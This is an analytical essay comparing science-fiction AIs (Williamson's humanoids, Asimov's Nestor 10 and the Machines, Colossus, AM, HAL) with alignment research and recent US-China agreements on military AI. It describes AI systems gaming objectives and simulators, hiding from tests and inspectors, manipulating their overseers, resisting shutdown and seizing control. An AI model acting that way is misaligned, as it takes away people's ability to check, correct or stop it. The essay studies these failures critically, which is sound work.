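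They argue that a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to prevent this. Describing one safe outcome is not enough, since the agent may be unable to bring it about, so the designer would need to describe a huge number of alternatives, perhaps millions or billions. Designers can rule out any particular failure once they have noticed it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

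One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its software still passes. The number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

The basic theorem unrealistically assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues think that a more realistic assumption would not remove the problem, but they have only examined a simplified case. They also prove that an agent with the right limits on its capabilities can do better than no agent at all, even if its objective is imperfect. In the town example, such an agent would be a machine that could use up the spare resources but was too weak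 to go further.

Williamson's story already contains a machine that its owner can correct. The Underhills' household android is a poor servant. It crashes the crockery and clears away a dinner that nobody has eaten, but it stops when Underhill tells it to, slowly and in the right tone.

The directive also mistakes a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do. In its example, an agent can stay at a useful intermediate stage or go on to the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but a very long stretch with little reward follows. If the designer mistakenly attaches even a twentieth of the large reward to the intermediate stage, the agent gets the most reward on average by staying there forever. Safety is largely an intermediate stage too, since people look after their health partly so that they can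 cook, travel and play football. The humanoids lengthen Aurora's life but take away most of what she wanted to do with it.

### The libertarian reading, and a reply

In 2018 the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives awards to fiction that defends liberty, added the story to its Prometheus Hall of Fame. Stoddard's appreciation for the society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, treats the story as a comment on Isaac Asimov's robots, whose Three Laws forbid them to harm people.

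In his earlier essay *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard suggests that the humanoids can stand for the socialist state and its planned economy. Owners exchange their property for lifelong care, those who refuse lose it through the courts, and a single organisation ends up producing everything. The humanoids are supposed to obey people, but their duty to prevent harm comes first and so justifies any restriction. He argues that conservatives of the 1940s saw economic regulation in much the same way, as a use of public welfare to destroy competitive markets.

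This reading fits the end of the takeover better than the beginning. The humanoids arrive as a company with a better product, attractive brochures and a free trial. Underhill's customers and his salesman leave him before any court is involved, and his human banker cuts off his credit because the new competitor looks so solid. The story could support a fear of monopolies as much as a fear of governments.

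Williamson told Tibbetts that the humanoids were a metaphor for a society that uses technology to limit the individual more and more. But he told Truesdale (1976), in *Classic Jack Williamson Interview*, that people could not survive without some social structure, and he criticised movements that raise the individual above society. He also thought that people could not save themselves without technology.

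Some of the protection in the story is worth having. Underhill, angry after a bad day, drives through a stop light into cross traffic. A humanoid pulls him over and tells him, politely and correctly, that he is endangering human life. The humanoids were also created in response to a war that had killed most of a planet's people. In the town example, a town that refused all protection would miss the improvement from *s* = 2 to *s* = 5.

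A rule can be good even if individuals can't refuse it. Drivers can't opt out of stop lights, for example, because the lights also protect other people. But a town's residents can vote to move or remove a stop light, and stop lights restrict only driving. The humanoids' rules cover everything from driving to sweets, and nobody living under them can change them.

At first, a human doctor treats Sledge's heart condition, and all Sledge needs from Underhill is money for the medicine. When Sledge later collapses beside his broken device, the humanoid stands still because his immunity forbids it to help. To get treatment, he has to give up that immunity and accept the machines' total service. They give him an injection that probably saves his life, and then they operate on his brain.

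## Asimov's robot stories: hidden disobedience and machines that run the economy

Williamson's humanoids follow a single directive, whereas Isaac Asimov's robots, which had been appearing in the same magazine since 1941, follow three rules ranked by priority. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. So a robot will walk into a furnace if ordered to, but it will refuse an order to push a person in or to stand by while someone drowns.

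The three laws first appear together in Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), where they make a robot malfunction. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool seventeen miles away, because they need it to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. The laws act in a robot's brain as pressures of different strengths. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which covers self-preservation. The engineer gave his order too casually for the Second Law, which covers obedience, to have much force. Speedy retreats from the danger near the pool, then turns back when it is far enough away for the order to outweigh the danger. It ends up circling at the distance where the two pressures balance, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan. One of the men breaks the loop, as Inside Science recounts, by putting himself in danger so that the First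 Law takes over.

### A source of plots

Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating the Laws. He said they held "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with new stories, a remark that the information-technology consultant Roger Clarke quotes in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls them a storytelling device in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* and says there would be no story if they worked perfectly. She was alarmed to find them in a US Navy report. Philosophers also cite the Laws. In *Artificial instinct* (2021), Zebrowski counts 13 mentions across nine chapters of a 2012 anthology on robot ethics. Some writers mention the Laws only to dismiss them, but she thinks that citing them so often has narrowed the field's view of what can go wrong.

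As a safety design, the Laws leave out most of what an engineer would need. They do not define harm. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot decides that hurt feelings count as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. The Laws also include no way to check that a robot follows them. Roger Clarke points out that a novelist can declare them part of the robot's brain, but a manufacturer would have to detect faults and tampering in every machine it made. A builder can also leave the Laws out, and *Asimov on building robots without the First Law* argues that in the real world, robots without them would soon appear.

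Asimov later defended the Laws as a description of what people expect from any tool, which is that it should be safe, do its job and last. The description is fair, but it doesn't include a method for building a tool that meets those expectations.

### "Little Lost Robot"

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), the manufacturer weakens the First Law because a customer insists. At Hyper Base, a cluster of asteroid stations, government scientists are developing a drive for interstellar travel. The men sometimes work in weak gamma rays, which are harmless to them for half an hour but can destroy a robot's brain. Robots keep rushing in to drag the men out. When the men argue that they are safe, the robots answer that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour.

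The government therefore asks the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, for a few machines with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but lets them stand by while something else does. The government offers the company a fortune and threatens it with anti-robot legislation if it refuses. To hide the change from the public, the company leaves serial numbers off every robot of that model and orders the modified ones never to reveal that they are different.

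Gerald Black, a frustrated young physicist, swears at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go lose itself. It hides on a cargo ship among 62 new robots of the same model, and all 63 deny having worked at the base. Susan Calvin, the company's head psychologist, arrives to find it. Nobody had told her that the modified robots existed. She advises the general in charge to destroy all 63, but her colleague Peter Bogert objects that they cost thirty thousand dollars each.

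Bogert can't see how the missing robot could hurt anyone, but Calvin describes a way. The robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, so the drop would not count as harm. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and let it fall.

She begins by interviewing every robot, which takes five hours, but Bogert analyses the recordings and finds nothing unusual. Next, a man sits in a chair while a weight falls towards him and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The First Law forces ordinary robots to leap forward even after they have worked out that he is safe. Nestor 10 is free to stay where it is, and Bogert hopes that surprise will make it start late. But Nestor 10 stays hidden by doing what the others do: all 63 robots leap, ten times in a row, and their timings show the same pattern.

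Calvin then looks for a response that Nestor 10 cannot fake. She tells the robots that electric cables lie between them and the man, and that touching one means death. Ordinary robots should run onto the cables anyway. Nestor 10, which has no duty to rescue anyone, should obey the Third Law and stay in its seat. This time none of them moves. When she questions them, they all explain that a robot that died on the way would not save the man and could never help anybody else. One of them had suggested this the night before, but they don't know which. It was Nestor 10, which could not make itself run onto the cables and so had persuaded the others to stay seated too.

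Calvin demands that the general separate the robots or destroy them. He refuses, and threatens her with prison if she makes the matter public. Then Black reports fresh scratches on the lock of the robots' compartment, made from the inside.

Calvin takes them as a sign that Nestor 10 is planning to escape, while Bogert calls the idea nonsense. As they argue, she finds a difference that she can use to identify it. Technicians at Hyper Base teach their robots physics, but the 62 newcomers have not had the lessons. Bogert tells each robot privately that deadly gamma rays will separate it from the person in danger, so it may as well sit still. The robots cannot talk to one another afterwards. Calvin sits in the chair herself. The rays are actually harmless infrared. Ordinary robots can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, so they stay put. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared,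 assumes that the others do too, and gets up to join the rush it expects, realising its mistake after two steps.

Calvin orders the robot to come to her. It approaches in jerks, muttering that it is intelligent and that no master must find it, and forces her to the ground. Black floods the room with real gamma rays for five seconds, destroying the robot. The general promises to destroy the other modified robots, and the 62 ordinary ones leave under a cover story.

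### Testing a machine that knows about the test

A test is informative only if a safe machine and an unsafe one are likely to respond differently. At the start, each robot has a 1 in 63 chance of being Nestor 10. The weight falls ten times and all 63 robots respond alike, so the chance for each is still 1 in 63. The test with the cables doesn't change it either. In the last test, an ordinary robot has no reason to stand up, so when one robot does, Calvin is almost certain it is Nestor 10.

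She also has advantages that an AI company usually lacks. She knows from a headcount that exactly one robot is modified, so if every robot passes a test, she knows the test has missed it. She also has 62 normal robots to compare it with. A company testing a new model doesn't know in advance whether there is a problem to find, and a model that behaves well throughout may be safe or may have recognised the test. Apollo Research met this difficulty when Claude 4.6 kept remarking that it was in a test. Those remarks at least warned the evaluators, whereas Nestor 10 gives no such warning.

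The trap works because Calvin measures something that Nestor 10 has not thought to hide. Bogert proposes asking the robots about wavelengths, but Calvin forbids it because Nestor 10 would deny any knowledge and be on its guard. Even so, the plan succeeds by only a fraction of a second.

The two experts never agree on what is wrong with the robot. Bogert thinks it is only obeying a very urgent order from Black, who had every right to command it. Calvin believes that all living things resent domination by their inferiors and that only a complete First Law keeps robots submissive. Bogert tells her she has a Frankenstein complex. The attack shows that he underestimated the danger, and the robot's boasting suggests that it was proud, as Calvin thought. But Bogert's explanation could still account for most of the plot, because a machine that mistook a figure of speech for an order and was clever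 enough to carry it out would lie to inspectors and coach its neighbours even if it resented no one.

Human secrecy caused much of the damage. The missing serial numbers let Nestor 10 disappear. The technicians had noticed that the modified robots were condescending but said nothing, partly because they did not want to lose the robots. Bogert calculated a small chance of a breakdown and would not show Calvin the figures. The same secrecy also helped her catch the robot, because the company had left physics out of the standard training for fear that people would ask why some robots needed it.

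### "The Evitable Conflict"

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four giant computers called the Machines direct the world's economy, one for each region. War, famine and unemployment have disappeared. The Machines cannot force anyone to follow their advice, but people follow it because it works.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, invites Calvin to his home to discuss some small faults. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden, Spain, are yielding too little, and a food plant in Tientsin, China, has laid off workers. None of this matters much in itself, but the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, and Byerley fears that if they fail, the wars will return.

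Byerley has already asked the research director of U.S. Robots to check the Machines. The director replied that no human could. His predecessors had used one artificial brain to help design a more complicated one, used that to design the next, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. When Byerley then had a Machine examine its own steel figures and explain the error, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

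So he toured the four regions. Ching, who governed the East from Shanghai, called his job a sinecure. He mentioned Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant had failed after the Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning him. Ngoma, in the Tropics, blamed the canal's delay on an engineer named Villafranca, whose faulty calculations had caused a cave-in. Villafranca had resigned, swearing that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska suspected that the northern company running the Almaden mines had ignored its Machine. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, explained why nobody could have fed the Machines false data. If someone entered an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, the Machine would reject the figure because it contradicted all its other data.

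Byerley has found that Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one of the Almaden businessmen belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that its members are disobeying the Machines so that the results will discredit the Machines. He wants to ban the Society, dismiss its members from responsible posts and make every applicant for an executive or technical job swear that he is not a member.

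Calvin tells him he has it backwards. When a manager ignores a Machine's advice, his disobedience becomes part of its data, and it allows for that next time. Suppose the right output is 110 tons of steel and the manager always makes a tenth more than the Machine recommends. The Machine recommends 100, and he makes the right amount while believing he has overruled it. If the Machines can do this, any error that remains is one they have chosen to leave. She thinks they are using small errors to move their opponents out of positions of influence. Vrasayana now works for the rival plant, Villafranca has left the canal, and the Almaden company is selling its mines.

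Roger Clarke describes these errors as a way of persuading people that the Machines are fallible and still need humans. In the story, Calvin says the errors have a harsher purpose.

### From protecting people to protecting the Machines

Calvin derives all this from the First Law. The Machines serve everyone, so for them the Law becomes a duty not to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm. She and Byerley agree that economic disruption harms humanity most, and that the most likely cause of such disruption is the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves for humanity's sake. They may hurt a few opponents, as little as possible, to spare more people. They must also conceal what they are doing, because the truth would hurt people's pride.

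Self-preservation comes last in the Three Laws, but by this reasoning it becomes the Machines' "first care". Nobody has strengthened their Third Law the way Speedy's makers strengthened his. Survival is instead an instrumental goal for them, as it is for Williamson's humanoids. The Second Law does not help anyone who wants to switch them off, because in Asimov's stories, as Roger Clarke notes, a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human being.

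The argument depends on replacing "a human being" with "humanity". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* treats the story as a forerunner of the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity. Asimov stated that law in *Robots and Empire* (1985) and ranked it above the other three. A roboticist in that novel objects that humanity is an abstraction, and that people can see and understand an injury to a particular person but can't point to an injury to humanity. Calvin's examples show how much the wider duty permits. She says the best future for humanity might be a pastoral world with fewer people, a society of castes or complete anarchy, and that the Machines would lead people there without telling them.

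### Why nobody can check

Calvin's explanation fits everything Byerley has found, but so does his own theory that the Society's members are sabotaging the economy, since saboteurs would also get poor results and lose their posts. The Machines might also have an ordinary fault, or be pursuing an aim unrelated to human welfare. Their refusal to explain the steel figures does not show which explanation is right, because Calvin expects silence from a benevolent Machine, and a harmful one would have just as much reason to keep quiet.

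Calvin predicts that Byerley will meet trouble at every turn if he tries to suppress the Society. That would be weak evidence too, because its members run factories and whole industries, and they would resist him with or without a Machine's help. A better test would be to find a record of the first answer Villafranca received. If it differed from the second, the Machine had misled him. Nobody looks for such a record, and Ngoma cannot find his papers on the case.

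In "Little Lost Robot", Calvin could compare the suspect with 62 ordinary robots, while in "The Evitable Conflict" she has no fifth Machine that she knows to be honest, and each of the four relies on the others' results. She has also admitted that her methods are almost useless on the Machines because they lack personality. She ends by asking Byerley to trust a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. She may well be right, since Asimov gives her the last explanation and no one refutes it. But Byerley, who heads the world's government, has no way to find out, so he has no real oversight of the Machines.

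### "How horrible!" and "Perhaps how wonderful!"

Byerley is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces it did not understand. She says the Machines now understand those forces and use them for people's good. She thinks this may be wonderful, since conflict will be avoidable for all time. She also tells Byerley that no one can stop the Machines. He never says he will drop his plan. The story ends as the fire goes out, without either of them deciding what to do.

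The events of the story support Calvin. The Machines have ended famine and war, and their victims lose influence but keep their livelihoods. The Machines are gentler than Byerley, who came to Calvin with a plan to ban a political society and admitted that it would restrict some civil liberties. Anyone who would rather have people in charge has to consider that even a decent, worried man was about to do this.

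Humanity used to be able to study the forces that governed it, such as the weather, and gain some power over them, as Ngoma's people did when they wiped out the tsetse fly. The Machines, unlike those forces, treat an attempt to remove them as a danger to humanity and quietly defeat it. Vrasayana and Villafranca never learn what they are accused of, so they cannot defend themselves. Roger Clarke adds that people's values change, so if builders fix the values of one period in their machines, a later society may struggle to win back the right to alter them. Calvin's case depends on the Machines having been right about humanity's good from the start, and her profession can no longer understand how they work.

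### Nayler's AI prime ministers

In Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025), Western countries have handed government to AI prime ministers through "the Rationalization", which is supposed to bring generations of peace and prosperity, according to The Irish Times' *The best new sci-fi/fantasy books* (2025). The prime ministers make the hard decisions, such as limiting energy use and food consumption, as Speculiction (2025) explains, and a reader's review on books.solarpunk.moe describes the parliaments as rubber stamps. The rival power is the Federation, whose dictator avoids death by moving his mind into new bodies.

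The Quill to Live's *Where The Axe Is Buried* (2025) adds that a republic bordering both powers has just installed its own AI prime minister. One of the AI minds starts to malfunction, and its measures bring the West into conflict with the Federation. One country rises up, and the unrest spreads as other prime ministers fail. Nurlan, a parliamentary staffer, tries to save his republic, but Reading Reality's *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler* (2025) reports that the attempt goes terribly wrong. Meanwhile, conspirators plot to replace the Federation's president using a device that can influence thoughts from a distance.

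Reviewers disagree about how believable this is. *Where the Axe is Buried* (2025), a review with the same title as the novel, calls both the permanent AI prime ministers and the undying president extremely unlikely, though useful for thinking about politics. Grossberg, in *Ray Nayler's Where the Axe is Buried offers realistic cautionary tale*, considers the book more balanced and realistic than most fiction about AI. Nayler and Asimov both make rule by machine attractive by comparing it with something worse, which is a dictatorship across the border for Nayler and the memory of world wars for Asimov.

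In the novel, the kind of conspiracy that Byerley suspects is real, and powerful hidden groups help bring down both systems, according to a review on Hardcover. The machines' authority is also public, so when an AI prime minister governs badly, people know whom to blame and can revolt. Asimov's Machines, by contrast, hold no office. Byerley and his four deputies keep their titles, and a citizen unhappy with the economy would complain to them.

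## Jones's Colossus and Ellison's AM: war computers that take command

Asimov's Machines only give advice and cannot force anyone to take it. The computer in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, controls its country's nuclear missiles and takes over the world in the name of peace. Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also begins with computers that governments built for the Cold War. Its computer, AM, kills almost everyone out of hatred and keeps five people alive to torture.

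The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Jones, D F* mentions a claim that Jones served as a commander in the Royal Navy throughout the Second World War. It rates his first novel, *Colossus*, the first book in its trilogy, as the best of the three.

### Why nobody can switch Colossus off

The novel is set in the 1990s in the United States of North America. Charles Forbin, a scientist in his early fifties, has spent twelve years building a computer to run the country's defences from inside the Rocky Mountains. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, he drives to the White House to report that it is ready. He knows thousands of people shared the work but thinks "his had been the guiding brain". He feels flat and very tired because he has never looked beyond this day.

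Forbin tries to warn the President about side effects by reminding him of an insecticide that killed the red mite's predators but left the mite thriving, until the army had to clear thousands of acres with flame-throwers. The President answers that people beat that plague. Forbin points out that they did so by withdrawing the insecticide, and that Colossus cannot be withdrawn: "The whole point is the Project's unstoppability."

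The President doesn't want to hear this. Every president since Roosevelt has carried responsibility for millions of lives, and he longs to hand it over. He dictates an order to activate Colossus in a little over forty-eight hours.

Forbin also worries about the final check before activation. When his team could find no more faults, someone suggested that Colossus could do this check better than they could, and they agreed. Colossus examined itself for three days and nights and was satisfied about an hour before the meeting. Byerley, in Asimov's story, at least asked his own experts before he asked a Machine to explain its figures.

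Forbin has doubts before Colossus is running, earlier than Victor Frankenstein does, but they change nothing. He calls them instinct and cannot prove them. He truthfully certifies that Colossus meets every requirement, and tells the President that responsibility has passed to him.

One of those requirements was that nobody could interfere. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's phrase that "no human being can touch Colossus". The reason is nuclear deterrence, which works by convincing an enemy that an attack will bring a devastating reply. But once the attack has happened, the reply saves nobody, so an enemy might hope that a president would lose his nerve. The enemy might also try to kill him before he could give the order. A sealed machine would not hesitate, but if it had an off switch, an enemy could bribe, threaten or kill whoever controlled the switch, so the designers didn't include one.

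The same reasoning explains why the President plans to give reporters diagrams and photographs of his greatest secret. A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it and believes in it.

A rough calculation suggests that making retaliation certain adds little deterrence. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 unit from an attack that went unanswered and lose 10 units from one that brought retaliation. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the enemy can expect (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10, or 1 − 11*p*. This is negative whenever *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%, so an enemy who reasons this way will hold back long before retaliation is certain. Raising *p* from 90% to 100% changes the expected result only from −8.9 to −10, and it means that nobody can stop a launch made in error.

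Certainty matters more against an enemy who thinks a surprise attack could push *p* below 9%. But a government can also respond by hiding its missiles and protecting its chain of command, which keeps people in charge. The American strategist Herman Kahn had already seen the conflict between certainty and control in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He wanted a deterrent to be both inexorable, so that no threat could hold it back, and controllable. He imagined a computer that would destroy the earth automatically if enough bombs fell on the United States, but rejected it largely because nobody could control it.

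The President in Jones's *Colossus* gives up corrigibility for security, as Sledge did when he sealed the humanoids' brain to keep out warlords. The seal that protects Colossus from the Soviets also prevents Forbin, its designer, from getting in.

### Guardian and the missiles

Soon after the President announces Colossus to the world, the machine reports that the Soviet Union has a similar one. The Soviets then reveal theirs, Guardian, and Colossus asks for a direct line to it. Forbin had not expected Colossus to ask for anything, but the request seems to fit its task of defending the country, and both governments approve.

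The two computers start with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no human knows, too quickly for either side's scientists to follow. The leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link. When they refuse the computers' demand to restore it, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot down the incoming missile until the link is restored. The leaders give way and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

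The leaders cannot switch off the machines, but they think they still control the cable connecting the two. The machines respond by using deterrence against their own governments. They are very good at it because they carry out their threats and nobody can frighten them or appeal to their pity, the same qualities the President wanted in a machine.

Forbin meets Academician Kupri, who built Guardian, and they plan to disarm the missiles secretly, a few at a time, during routine maintenance. Meanwhile the computers tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington and aim both arsenals at the rest of the world. They decide that Kupri and other Guardian scientists are redundant and have human agents kill them.

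Colossus watches Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones. To get some privacy, Forbin pretends to have an affair with his colleague Cleo Markham, who carries messages to the other conspirators. On the day he reported to the President, Forbin had noticed the cameras in the White House corridors and wondered how anyone could bear them. He had thought Colossus would make most of that security unnecessary.

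Colossus then declares that it controls the world. It orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight and to remove the island's residents. While Forbin argues with it about its plans for humanity, he hears of a nuclear explosion at an American missile silo. Colossus had detected the sabotage and set off the warhead. As punishment, it destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

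Forbin begs Colossus to kill him. It refuses and tells him that he and the rest of humanity will come to respect and even love it. Forbin answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is "Never?" The 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, ends with "Never!" instead.

In the first chapter, the President plans to get rid of Forbin by making him head of a university and giving him a medal. By the end, Forbin is the machine's link with humanity, which makes him both the most important man in the world and the machine's prisoner.

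### Peace on the machine's terms

Colossus offers an end to war and a better life for everyone who obeys. Two governments had enough weapons to destroy each other many times over, and a full nuclear war would have killed far more people than Colossus does. Someone who thought such a war was likely might accept the machine's rule as the lesser evil.

The case is weaker because Colossus does all this killing to protect its own control. No country had attacked another when the missiles were fired at Texas and the Soviet Union. The people of Los Angeles die because some engineers tampered with a warhead. Colossus may believe, as Asimov's Machines do, that peace depends on its survival. Self-preservation would then be an instrumental goal for it too, but Colossus pursues it with nuclear weapons, whereas the Machines only cause a few opponents to lose their jobs. People who have given up the power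 to refuse Colossus also can't hold it to its promise of plenty.

The last book, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), takes the idea further. Martians want to take oxygen from the earth. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Colossus lets them proceed because it has calculated that the sun will one day swallow the earth but spare Mars, where humanity will need a refuge. Colossus is trying to benefit humanity billions of years from now at the expense of people alive today, who need the oxygen. Forbin dies destroying the machinery that collects it, and Colossus and the Martians settle on a slower method that leaves life on earth undisturbed. Colossus stays on as humanity's guardian until people have learnt enough to guard themselves.

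### "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"

According to iiab.live's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, Ellison showed the first six pages to Frederik Pohl, who paid him in advance, and finished the story in a single night in 1966. It appeared in the magazine *If* in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award the next year.

In the story, the Cold War has turned into a world war too complicated for people to manage. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground computer to run it, and keep expanding these machines until they honeycomb the planet. One day AM becomes self-aware, links the three systems and uses their weapons to kill everyone except four men and a woman. "AM" first stood for "Allied Mastercomputer", then "Adaptive Manipulator" and finally "Aggressive Menace". AM itself takes the name from "I think, therefore I am".

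The five have been inside AM for 109 years. It keeps them from ageing or dying and has changed most of them for its own amusement. Benny, once a brilliant scientist, now looks and behaves like an ape. Gorrister, who used to campaign for peace, no longer cares about anything. Ted, the narrator, insists that AM has left his mind alone, though his belief that the others all hate him suggests otherwise.

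The story begins with Gorrister's corpse hanging upside down, drained of blood. Then the real Gorrister walks in, and the survivors realise that the corpse is another of AM's tricks. Nimdok has a vision of tinned food in distant ice caverns, and because they are starving, they set out on foot. On the way, Benny tries to climb to the surface, and AM destroys his eyes. A monstrous bird raises a hurricane that throws them through the tunnels. AM tells them they may kill the bird for food and gives them bows, arrows and a water pistol.

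AM also speaks directly into Ted's mind. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes the speech, in which AM describes its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits. AM says that if the word "hate" were written on every tiny part of them, it would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans. Ted thinks AM hates people because they gave it the ability to think and create but built it only for war, so it could do nothing with its gifts and go nowhere. He believes it is taking revenge on the species that made it.

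They reach the caverns and find the tins, but have nothing to open them with. Benny attacks Gorrister and begins to eat his face. Ted sees that AM can keep them alive but cannot bring back the dead. He grabs a spear of ice and kills Benny and Gorrister. Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted then kills her. AM stops him before he can kill himself.

Ted thinks hundreds of years have passed, and he is still alive. AM has turned him into a soft, slow, jelly-like thing that cannot hurt itself, and it alters his sense of time to make him suffer more. He wants to scream but has no mouth. He takes some comfort in having freed the others.

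Readers know about AM's motive only from Ted, a captive whose mind AM can enter at will. But AM's behaviour supports Ted's account, since the torture serves no other purpose.

### Malice and indifference

Colossus uses violence to remove obstacles or punish interference, so it would have little reason to hurt people who obeyed it completely. AM torments its captives even though they are helpless, because it wants them to suffer.

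Most technical accounts expect the second kind of harm, largely because a system's instrumental goals can bring it into conflict with people even if it has no feelings about them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in 2008, when he wrote that an AI that neither loves nor hates people can still use their atoms for something else.

Hatred is also an unusually specific goal. To torture Ted, AM has to know what he dreads and value his dread. The goals that systems pick up by mistake are usually much duller, such as going to where a coin used to be or winning an evaluator's approval, and they leave out human suffering altogether. That omission is dangerous, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in their work on incomplete objectives, but an indifferent machine would not keep five people alive for a century in order to hurt them.

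Ellison's explanation for AM's hatred relies on human psychology. A very talented person locked in a cell with nothing to do might well come to hate the jailer, but engineers have no particular reason to expect this of a machine unless its design or training produces it.

Training could, however, produce something close to malice by another route. Developers teach AI systems in great detail what people like and dislike, and a small error can make a system that has learnt this pursue what people dislike. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described such an error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly when a programming mistake reversed the reward. They had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote almost nothing else. The researchers were asleep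 and found out only when the training had finished.

Betley, Tan and colleagues found a stranger example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The model seems to have learned an attitude towards the user as well as a habit of writing insecure code.

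Neither experiment involved anything like AM's lasting grudge, and neither model had to feel anything to behave as it did. But a machine that aims to do harm is dangerous whether or not it feels hatred. The risk is greater with weapons, because their makers want them to work out what will hurt an enemy. AM's builders had already made killing its job, and it stopped distinguishing between their enemies and everyone else.

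### What the United States and China have agreed

Current policy is more cautious than that of Jones's President. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrow pledge, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and adds that China's official summary made the same point.

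Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also ruled out slowing American AI development.

They met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The first description would require a person to be involved even when a drone picks a single target, while the second might cover only the start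 of a campaign.

China's published account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording does not mention military decisions. The press reports of a military agreement are based on Bessent's interview, whereas the narrower 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons appears in official texts from both governments.

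TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which actions count as major under the new agreement, how much human participation is enough and how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell whether an officer really makes a decision or just confirms a computer's recommendation, because that depends on software and habits inside a command post. The experiment on correcting AI errors suggests that an officer with only minutes to decide may simply accept the recommendation.

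Human approval takes time, and a government that suspects its rival of skipping it will be tempted to skip it too. This makes the safeguard hard to separate from the race to build better AI, although Bessent argued that the two are unrelated and said the United States must stay ahead in that race. Forbin complains to the President of similar haste in the old race to the moon, when everyone was so anxious to get there first that they hardly considered why they were going.

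Current American plans would both expand military AI and preserve human judgment. In September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also describes two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces and protect service members' skills. Congress has not passed either bill.

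Even a written promise of human involvement would need to specify when a person has to be involved. Jones's President takes part in the decision only once, when he signs the order to activate Colossus two days before it starts work. That order covers every missile the machine will ever fire.

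## Clarke's HAL 9000: conflicting orders and resistance to shutdown

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has an off switch, unlike Jones's Colossus. When people plan to use it, HAL kills four crew members.

Clarke worked on the novel and Stanley Kubrick's film of the same name at the same time. In an author's note to the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), he recalls revising the manuscript after watching scenes shot from an earlier version of the story. In one early draft, the computer was a robot called Socrates, which refused to turn off the oxygen of two hibernating men, Kaminski and Whitehead, because Asimov's First Law forbade it. In the finished version, HAL has no such law and kills Kaminski and Whitehead, among others.

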